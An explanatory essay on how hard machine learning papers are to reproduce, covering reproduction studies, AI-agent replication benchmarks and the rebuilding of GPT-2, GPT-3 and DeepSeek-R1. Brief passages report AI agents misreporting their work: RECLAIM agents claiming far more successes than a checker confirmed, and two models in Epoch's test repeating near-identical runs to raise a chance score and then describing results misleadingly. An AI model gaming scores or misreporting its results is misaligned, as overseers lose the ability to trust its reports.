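Over several years, the machine learning researcher Edward Raff tried to implement the algorithms in 255 papers without using any code the authors had released. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5 percent, as he reported in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). He counted a paper as reproduced if his version supported at least 75 percent of its claims.

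Raff also looked at which features of the papers were linked to success. Readability had the strongest link, although he rated it himself and may have remembered the papers he managed to implement as clearer. He did better with papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, such as how far each step moves the weights. He did worse when the algorithm was difficult or needed a lot of compute, and when the paper contained many equations. He also did worse with papers whose pseudocode was only a brief list of steps than with papers that had none. He worked without the authors' code, and whether they had released it made no clear difference to his success, so code sharing doesn't seem to be a sign of a clearer paper.

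When Raff got stuck, he sometimes wrote to the authors. He reproduced about 85 percent of the papers whose authors answered, and a far smaller share of those whose authors didn't. Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, but the result resembles what Collins found among laser builders, who succeeded after a telephone call or a visit.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) argues that Raff's 63.5 percent success rate in reproducing papers is probably too high for machine learning as a whole. Raff chose papers that suited a software library he was writing, so most of them concerned statistical methods, and each algorithm he implemented could make the next one easier. His figure may be a better guide to what a serious rival could do than to the field's average, since a rival would also give the job to somebody with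 years of experience on similar systems.

### What released code adds

Gundersen and colleagues set out to reproduce 30 of the most cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't realistically get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the remaining 22, using the original code when it was available, and did not contact the authors.

| What the authors had released | Studies | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
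|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Counting partial successes, the team reproduced six of the seven studies with code and five of the 15 without it. The sample is tiny, and by Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would turn up about 6 percent of the time if code had no effect, just above the usual 5 percent threshold. The difference is clearer for full successes alone, which were five of seven with code and one of 15 without it (p about 0.004). But a study could count as a full success if every experiment the team finished agreed with the original, and the team left some experiments unfinished in every study that came with code.

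The time limit may explain much of the difference. Of the ten data-only studies that ended in failure or no result, seven reached the 40-hour limit, although the team also recorded some hopeless attempts as having used the full 40 hours. A motivated rival could work for 400 hours. The experiment therefore shows that missing code makes reproduction harder, but not how many of those studies a more patient team would have reproduced.

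Studies with incomplete or poorly documented code were reproduced about as often as the others with code, perhaps because even messy code shows details that the text leaves unclear. Two studies came with only a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The team treated these studies as having no code and reproduced neither.

Problems with data were more damaging. In five studies, the dataset the team found online didn't match the one in the paper, and all five attempts failed. The team had already dropped studies whose data it couldn't get, so the data-only success rate of one in three is probably higher than the rate for methods-only releases that also withhold the dataset.

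### A small sample behind a large estimate

These 22 attempts now support an estimate for tens of thousands of papers. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check what was documented and shared for 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with public code rose from 13 to 69 percent, and the share with both public code and data rose from 11 to 64 percent.

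Coakley and colleagues then applied the earlier success rates, 86 percent for papers with code and data and 33 percent for papers with data only, to estimate how many papers could be reproduced. In 2024, about 64 percent of the papers had public code and data, and about 27 percent had public data but no code. The estimate for that year is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 64 percent, compared with 28 percent for 2014. Nobody tried to reproduce the papers, and the researchers describe the result as an approximation that assumes the two rates hold for every year and conference.

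Those rates are very uncertain because they come from only seven studies with code and 15 without it. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 97 percent with code and from 15 to 58 percent without it. The 2024 estimate would fall to about 35 percent if both rates were at the bottom of their ranges and rise to about 78 percent if both were at the top.

A newer check suggests that access to code is less of a guarantee of reproduction than the 86 percent figure implies. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, reviewed all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the ICML 2026 conference, fewer than 1 percent of submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that SAI's system downloaded the available code and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the papers. Of the 168 papers, 104 had released code.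 SAI completed 105 reproductions, confirming more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight of them and more than 40 percent in 34.

SAI's standard was much stricter than Gundersen's, under which a study could count as a partial success if only one experiment matched. Some of SAI's failures came from missing files or code that wouldn't run, and others may have come from false claims. Failures caused by false claims are not evidence of delay, because a rival gains no capability from a technique that doesn't work. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each to reproduce.

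### How an unstated choice changes the result

Suppose a paper describes training a language model to minimize the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, or piece of text. One batch of training data contains a ten-token answer and a 990-token answer. Averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives the short answer 1 percent of the weight, while averaging within each answer first and then averaging the two results gives it 50 percent. Both methods fit the paper's description and run without an error message, so a reader who picks the wrong one may get disappointing results and not know why.

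Implementation details can matter more than a paper's main idea. PPO is a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom et al., 2020) examined nine small techniques in PPO's code, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the size of the training steps, that its published description had mentioned only in passing or left out. These techniques accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an older algorithm, TRPO. Someone who correctly implemented only the main equations in the PPO paper would have missed most of that advantage.

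Gaps like these are common. In Gundersen's sample, 12 of the 22 papers described some part of the implementation ambiguously. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. They could retrieve code for 87 papers and found 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Most involved incomplete code or a mismatch between the paper's description and what the code did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged one in ten to be wrong or trivial.

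Authors can't warn readers that their paper differs from their code if they haven't noticed it themselves. Similarly, the circuit diagram in the laser study was correct but didn't show the length of the wires. Released code, however, contains the choice missing from the paper, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Without the code, a reader has to guess, and an AI agent can make many more guesses than a person.

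### What form should a recipe take?

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Meta, tested how well agents followed written descriptions of improvements to language-model training. The tasks came from a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three through a series of records, each with public code.

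For each of 19 records, the researchers gave an agent the previous record's code and asked it to match the next one. Some agents received no description of the improvement. Others received pseudocode, a prose description, a "mini-paper" or a combination. The score was the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR):

FSR = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here t_old is the training time of the previous record, t_new is the time of the record to match, and t_agent is the time the agent achieved. If the old record was ten minutes, the new one was eight and the agent's time was nine, the agent recovered half the speedup. An agent that made no improvement scored zero, and one that made training slower scored below zero.

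Without a description, every agent recovered less than 20 percent of the speedup on average. The table gives the scores for agents that received descriptions. Each range covers five ways of organizing the agent's search for a solution.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mini-paper | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
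| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

OpenAI's o3-mini did far better with pseudocode than with either kind of text. Pseudocode puts the operations in order, so the reader has fewer decisions to make before writing the program. If the same is true of other readers, publishing pseudocode would reveal much more than describing the same technique in prose.

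The other models' results don't fit such a simple rule. Among the single descriptions, the mini-paper worked best for Claude in four of the five kinds of search, and Gemini did about as well with it as with pseudocode. DeepSeek-R1 gained most from having all three descriptions together, while adding text to the pseudocode usually made o3-mini worse, perhaps because it handled long instructions poorly. The usefulness of a description thus depended partly on the model using it, as von Hippel's account of sticky information would predict.

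The agents had a great advantage over somebody who has only a paper: they started each task with working code that lacked only one improvement. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier attempts instead, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third, evidently because its mistakes accumulated. A rival that has to rebuild a long series of unreleased improvements could have the same problem, even with a good description of each one.

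All four models date from early 2025 and are now well behind the best available, so the scores are out of date. The comparison of formats may be too, because a model that can follow a full paper would need pseudocode less.

### From PaperBench to RECLAIM

PaperBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, required agents to write much more, because they had to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without seeing the original code. Giulio Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide each replication into many small requirements, and agents earned credit for each one they met. The best agent at the time, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41 percent after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27 percent. The model was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

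Those results are a baseline from models that are now several generations old. The scores also include partial credit, so a score of 21 percent doesn't mean that an agent reproduced 21 percent of the papers.

More recently, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce a complete result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. The researchers chose one central result from each paper in advance, normally from the experiment that needed the least computing to support the main claim, and decided how close an agent had to come. The agent received the paper, any materials released with it and enough computing time for the experiment, up to 96 hours on one H100 chip. A separate language model then traced each number back to the run that had produced it, so an agent couldn't pass by copying the answer from the paper.

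| What the authors had released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent for this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code (data public) | 33 | 12% | 15% (Muse Spark 1.2) |

All four agents succeeded least often on papers without released code. But the rows contain different papers. Authors who withhold code may work on harder problems, write less complete descriptions or have less reliable results, and any of these could lower the success rate even if the missing code had no effect. Some of the released code may also have been in the agents' training data, which would inflate the success rates in the first two rows.

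Chance could also explain part of the pattern. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fall from 41 to 12 percent is too large to dismiss as luck, but the fall from 27 to 12 percent is only the difference between nine papers and four, which could be luck. This second comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of withholding code when the weights are unavailable anyway.

A better experiment would have an agent try to reproduce the same paper twice, once with its code and once without. Salunkhe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, AutoExperiment, that comes closer to this design by hiding up to five functions in the working code of four papers. Hiding all the code for a hundred papers would show the effect of withholding code far more clearly than any comparison of papers that differ in other ways.

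Salunkhe and colleagues also left the strongest models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) out of *RECLAIM* because of their cost, so the 15 percent figure is a poor estimate of what a well-funded rival could achieve at the end of 2026.

### Why the agents failed

The agents seldom ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of their budget. Gundersen's team, by contrast, often ran out of time.

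The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. More than half of these cases involved papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually tested it against a reported figure before spending much compute on it. Intermediate results can therefore help someone reproducing a paper as much as instructions do, because they make it possible to find errors early. A developer who reports only the final score gives rivals much less to check their work against.

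Agents also judged their own work unreliably. They claimed 128 successes, but the separate checker confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and achieved ten, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and achieved 27. A rival would need people or another system to tell real replications from false ones, though the paper's reported numbers make that easier.

Some attempts that fell short of the full result still made useful progress. On papers with code but no weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a verified partial result in 22 of 33 attempts, and an engineer could continue from there. An agent's attempt cost $12.21 on average, compared with a median of $8,900 for SAI, mainly because *RECLAIM* required one inexpensive result from each paper, while SAI tried to check all the results.

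Because attempts to reproduce a paper are cheap, a rival can make many. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 people used coding agents to try to reproduce ICML papers in a 19-day event organized by Hugging Face and AlphaXiv. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* notes that many AI papers come without code or are hard to reproduce. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that the participants examined 2,226 papers. Automated judging confirmed at least one claim in 51 percent of them and every claim in 266, or about 12 percent.

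Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers in that event. Some of the disagreement may come from flawed papers, but some must come from differences between attempts, so a single failure is weak evidence that nobody can rebuild a system. *RECLAIM* gave each agent only one try at each paper. A rival needs only one success and can then copy the working code freely.

### Inventing the method instead of reading it

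If an agent could easily invent a technique by itself, a developer would gain little by keeping the paper secret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models to develop a training technique as good as SDPO, which people invented recently and in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

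GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement by a generous count. Its method slowed training, and Epoch credited it with 15 percent after adjusting for that. Fable 5 made no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and then described their results misleadingly.

Comparing these models with ones that knew the method should show how much the paper helps. Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra partly reimplemented SDPO and got the highest score in the test, but it didn't match the original score. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave the paper to Fable 5, which fell short of the original score.

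Knowledge of the method therefore seems to have helped Astra, though Astra was a newer model and may have done better anyway. Even with the paper, getting the technique to perform well still took work. The test covered only one technique, so it can't show how often this happens. The results do fit the theory section's distinction between a rival who lacks an idea and one who has the idea but lacks a working version, and the AI agents in this test had trouble in both positions.

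### How quickly the gap is closing

AI agents can now turn many papers into running experiments for a few dollars, and they sometimes reproduce the exact result without any starting code. They are much better at running existing code. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun code that the benchmark's designers had already found to work. Agents do worse when papers with broken code have not been screened out, as the 41 percent in *RECLAIM* shows.

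Nobody appears to have tested each new generation of leading models on reproducing the same set of papers without code, so there is no direct measure of how fast the gap is closing. PaperBench and *RECLAIM* used different papers and scoring rules, so the fall from 21 to 15 percent between them doesn't mean that agents got worse.

Results on related tasks suggest rapid progress. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve an open-weight model through further training. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to speed up the training of a small image classifier, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly made minor adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, while the newer Fable introduced ideas of its own. These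 results show better engineering and some invention, but they don't measure replication, because neither task required following a paper.

People will also use AI to help them replicate papers. In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 while they tried to make a model-training script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If replication sped up by the same factor of 1.8, a job that took Gundersen's full 40 hours with the older model would take about 22 with the newer one. Some replication work may speed up less, particularly working out a choice the paper doesn't state when each guess requires a long training run.

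If these gains carry over to replication, the extra delay from withholding code should shrink fastest for techniques that are cheap to test. An agent can try both ways of averaging the loss on a small model in an afternoon. When each test costs millions of dollars, a rival can't afford many wrong guesses, and even with a perfect copy of the code it would still have to pay to train the weights.

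## Rebuilding leading language models

The reproduction experiments mostly avoided the cost of a large training run. Companies and volunteers who tried to match a leading language model had to pay that cost or find a sponsor, and several documented their work. The table groups five well-known models by what their developers released and measures each lag from the original model's announcement.

| Release regime | Model | What stayed private | Later model of similar strength | Lag |
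|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method, then weights in stages | GPT-2 (February 2019) | Largest weights for 264 days; training code and data | OpenGPT-2 (open weights) | 6 months |
| Method only | GPT-3 (May 2020) | Weights, training code, full dataset | Gopher (closed) | 7 months |
| | | | OPT-175B (weights on request) | 23 months |
| Neither | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Method and weights | Claude 3 Opus (closed) | 12 months |
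| | | | Llama 3.1 405B (open weights) | 16 months |
| Neither | o1 (preview, September 2024) | Method and weights | DeepSeek-R1 (open weights) | 4 months |
| Weights with part of the method | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Training code and data | Magistral Medium (closed), slightly weaker | 5 months |

### GPT-2: a staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in four sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and the smallest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the three larger models because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. OpenAI released the second size in May and the third in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the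 release of the largest on November 5.

By early June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size. He had never used this kind of model or Google's specialized chips before. Leahy estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used.

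Leahy had to guess several details the GPT-2 paper left out, such as how OpenAI changed the size of the training steps over time and how it joined separate documents together. His model was much worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* compares their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On one standard test his model scored 43.8 and GPT-2 scored 18.7, and on another the scores were 109.5 and 8.6. He thought he had found the problems and could fix them easily. But after talking to other researchers, he had decided not to release the model, so nobody found out whether he was right.

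Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better that August. They had no experience with language models either, but they started from the published code for Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and kept most of its settings. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again donated. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, Gwern judged its writing good, though perhaps not quite as good as GPT-2's.

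The students also had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had collected web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, but had said little about how it cleaned them. The students wrote to OpenAI several times for details without success. They discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens, but later found that OpenAI had kept documents as short as 40. This wrong guess evidently didn't matter much, since the scores were still close.

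Gokaslan and Cohen put their weights online, so anyone could download a model roughly as strong as GPT-2 more than two months before OpenAI released its own. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Most of these groups hadn't published a full-size model, and some, including the Grover team, deliberately followed OpenAI's cautious approach. The public therefore waited six months for a substitute partly because other researchers held back.

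Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable for GPT-2, because "motivated actors can still replicate results". They had monitored online forums and found some people discussing misuse, most of whom seemed to know little about machine learning, but no sign that anyone was carrying it out. Delaying the release may therefore have prevented little harm, although OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't observe governments or skilled criminals.

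Even a matching score doesn't guarantee an equally useful model. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas (2026) describes training several GPT-2-style models at home. Some predicted text better than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but did worse after he trained them further to follow instructions. His leading explanation was that OpenAI had used more training data than today's rules of thumb recommend for a model that size.

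### GPT-3: a paper without the weights

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published the design and main training settings in May 2020 and soon offered hosted access, but withheld the weights. In 2022, Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, the fullest study of what happened next.

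DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But it didn't publish a paper about Gopher for another year and never released the weights. Companies in South Korea, Israel and China announced models of roughly GPT-3's size during 2021. Large AI companies therefore lagged by about a year or less, while outside researchers who wanted the weights of such a model had to wait 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022.

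Even that figure is probably too low. Meta gave the OPT-175B weights only to researchers who applied. Cottier counted the model as GPT-3's equal because its average accuracy on 14 tests was within about 2 percent of GPT-3's, but in January 2023 he added that it was very likely a significantly weaker model overall. A stricter date would be February 2023, 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, when Meta reported that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. LLaMA's weights leaked the following week.

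Cottier estimated what it took to build the two models. The ranges in brackets are his 90 percent confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

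He concluded that the biggest obstacle to matching GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by finding people who knew how to train such large models. On average, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. A team could partly make up for a lack of compute with expertise, and vice versa. With about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because that budget left little room for mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it.

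Cottier also estimated the effect of publishing or withholding particular items. The table below includes GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model by the volunteer group EleutherAI.

| Item | Estimated effect | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training code withheld | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months | 1–6 months |
| Training code withheld | Delayed OPT-175B by two weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Dataset and data-processing code withheld | Delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks | 1–10 weeks |
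| Training settings published | Saved 8 percent of the compute for a replication | 1–20 percent |

These numbers are Cottier's best guesses, informed by talks with about 30 experts, and he warned that many could be off by a large factor. They are still unusually direct estimates of how much withholding code delays someone building a large model. The missing code delayed volunteers about four times as long as it delayed Meta, but in both cases the cost of training new weights caused much more of the wait.

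DeepMind and Google did not need GPT-3's code or weights to build similar models. They already had the chips, data and engineers, and Cottier thinks they lacked the knowledge that such a large language model would be so useful. They learned this from the GPT-3 paper and the excitement about the model. He estimated that without the relevant papers, it would have taken another six months (range 1 to 18) for anyone else to discover a model like GPT-3 or the research behind it.

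For rivals like these, the date of the paper mattered more than the release of any weights or code. OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by about nine, partly to slow wider access to such models. Cottier thinks both delays probably slowed their spread significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. A company that only needed to learn that GPT-3 worked would presumably have lost about four months at most, and less if it had heard rumors.

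### Did EleutherAI fail to build GPT-3?

EleutherAI started in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3, according to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (*EleutherAI*, 2022). Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group assembled an 800-gigabyte dataset called the Pile and released models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters.

The group then ran short of compute. VentureBeat reported that training a model of GPT-3's size would have taken more than two years, even with the generous supply of chips Google had donated. A cloud company, CoreWeave, offered better hardware, but EleutherAI described the following year as one of chip shortages, shipping delays and "aggressively boring debugging". It released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) wrote that they believed this was the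 largest model of its type with public weights, but it was about a ninth of GPT-3's size and performed significantly worse.

Cottier counted EleutherAI's work as an unsuccessful attempt to replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI members replied that they had chosen not to build a model of that size. Both accounts could be partly true, because a group that has to wait a year for chips may reasonably decide to build something smaller. If EleutherAI could have built a full-size model but preferred other work, outsiders might have had an open equivalent sooner, and the 23-month lag overstates how hard the replication was.

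The French government's research agencies provided about €3 million worth of supercomputer time for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that more than a thousand researchers worked on. Anyone has been able to download the weights since July 2022. A sponsor can therefore make a capability available to people who have the published methods but could not afford the training run.

### GPT-4 and o1: no method to follow

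OpenAI had not disclosed how it built GPT-4, so competitors could only try to match its test scores. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8 percent in March 2024, almost a year after GPT-4's release.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4 across a broad range of tests, came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. It scored 87.3 percent on MMLU and solved 89 percent of the problems on a common programming test, compared with 67 percent for the original GPT-4. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers, had already rated an earlier open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, above the original GPT-4 in April 2024.

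OpenAI disclosed slightly more about o1, which it previewed on September 12, 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering, and it published charts showing that o1's accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model 69 days later. It released the weights of the finished version, DeepSeek-R1, on January 20, 2025. That was 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full version. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for high school students, R1 got 79.8 percent of answers right on the first try. The full o1 got 79.2 percent and the preview 44.6 percent.

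OpenAI's announcement confirmed that the general approach worked, which may have saved DeepSeek from trying others. But DeepSeek had published the learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, and it already had a strong language model to train further. So DeepSeek did some of the work before it had anything to copy, though outsiders don't know how much. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which DeepSeek denied.

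### Rebuilding the training behind DeepSeek-R1

Contrary to the usual arrangement, DeepSeek released R1's weights along with a paper about the method, but withheld the training code and data. People who only wanted to use such a model could download it, but researchers who wanted to make their own reasoning models still had reason to rebuild R1, and they began within days.

The core of the method is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and each attempt gets a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm, called GRPO, then gives attempt i an advantage:

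A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four attempts is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised an experimental version of the model, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71 percent on AIME. To make R1 itself, the company added several stages of training on selected examples, including one stage with about 800,000.

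Other groups quickly reproduced the basic effect at small scale. On January 24, four days after the release, a Berkeley group led by Jiayi Pan announced TinyZero, for which it had used the method on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model learned to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, and the compute cost less than $30. The next day, a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics after training on only 8,000 problems.

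Some of these early results were less impressive than they seemed. Many groups started from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A few months later, researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere gave one Qwen model random rewards, regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. A rising score in a small experiment with Qwen therefore wasn't good evidence that a group had reproduced what DeepSeek did.

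Matching DeepSeek's results at a larger scale took longer. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and scored 30 percent on AIME. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent after reinforcement learning on a model of the same size and family. The researchers attributed the gap to details missing from DeepSeek's paper. In March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release, they published a modified method called DAPO, along with its code and data. It scored 50 percent.

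The largest single gain came from replacing problems on which the model's attempts were all right or all wrong. Under the formula above, every reward for such a problem equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from it. DAPO drops these problems and substitutes others, which raised the score from 42 to 50 percent. Averaging the loss over all tokens instead of within each answer first, the previous section's example, added only about one point, though it also made training more stable. A reader could derive the need for the first change from the published equation, but the paper did not indicate how much it would matter.

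Hugging Face began a project called Open R1 in January to rebuild the missing code and data. The first of three planned steps, matching one of the small models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, took four months. Hugging Face collected R1's outputs itself for this step, so it needed R1's weights. It left the reinforcement learning for the later steps.

The French company Mistral came closer to an independent replication of the method. In June 2025, nearly five months after R1's release, it announced Magistral Medium, which it had trained with its own reinforcement learning system and without copying reasoning from other models. The training raised the model's AIME score from about 27 to 74 percent, a little below R1's. Mistral already had a strong model, experienced staff and the R1 paper, so five months may be a reasonable guide to how long a competent company needed, though nobody outside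 Mistral knows when it started the work.

DeepSeek revealed more of the method in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million to train the model that R1 started from. A rival that already had a suitable model therefore needed to spend fairly little on compute, which would make missing know-how a larger part of the obstacle than it had been for GPT-3.

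### Why less disclosure went with shorter waits

An open equivalent took at least 23 months to appear after GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published. It took 16 months after GPT-4 and four months after o1, although OpenAI had published neither method. The wait would have shortened whatever OpenAI published, because between 2020 and 2025 the number of companies training large language models grew, as did their budgets, their staff's experience and the supply of chips. The shorter waits are therefore not evidence that publishing less speeds up rivals.

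Compute also became cheaper. Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's had two years earlier, mainly because Meta had newer chips. Someone who couldn't afford a replication in 2020 might have been able to afford one in 2022 without learning anything new about the method. The tasks also differed, since matching GPT-3 required a huge training run from scratch, while DeepSeek could turn an existing model into R1 with much less compute.

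Some lags were largely time before anyone started work. Cottier estimated that Meta needed about 78 days to get from the start of the OPT project to a trained model, only about a ninth of the 23-month lag. Meta could have afforded the attempt much earlier, so the lag mostly reflects how long it took to decide that releasing a GPT-3 equivalent was worthwhile. Similarly, Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3, apparently because it had focused less than DeepMind on making language models larger.

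These lags also leave out people who never tried to rebuild a model, perhaps because they saw what training GPT-3 would cost or because hosted access was enough. Most private successes are missing too. The public knows that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019 only because those groups talked to OpenAI.

Statistical adjustment cannot separate these influences with only five models, all famous enough to attract imitators. It is more informative to compare how different teams fared without the same item, as Cottier did for GPT-3's code, because Meta and EleutherAI faced similar prices and had read the same paper.

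### Writing the know-how down

Replicators have also published much of what the original developers did not write up. Meta released the code for OPT-175B together with a logbook of more than 100 pages that its engineers kept during training. Hardware failed so often that the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continued with smaller training steps. At one point they switched to a simpler optimization algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

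Papers seldom report failures like these. Readers of the logbook learn that such failures are normal and which remedies worked for Meta, but they don't always learn how to tell which spikes are serious. Some entries apply only to Meta's machines.

Later guides are more systematic. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training, most of them hardware faults. In February 2025, Hugging Face published a guide to training on many chips, and that October it published a longer one about building a small model called SmolLM3. In the second guide, the team describes discarding a run after a trillion tokens. The model was doing slightly worse than it should have because different chips had used the same random seed to set their initial weights. The program gave no error message, so a team that didn't know what score to expect might never have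 noticed.

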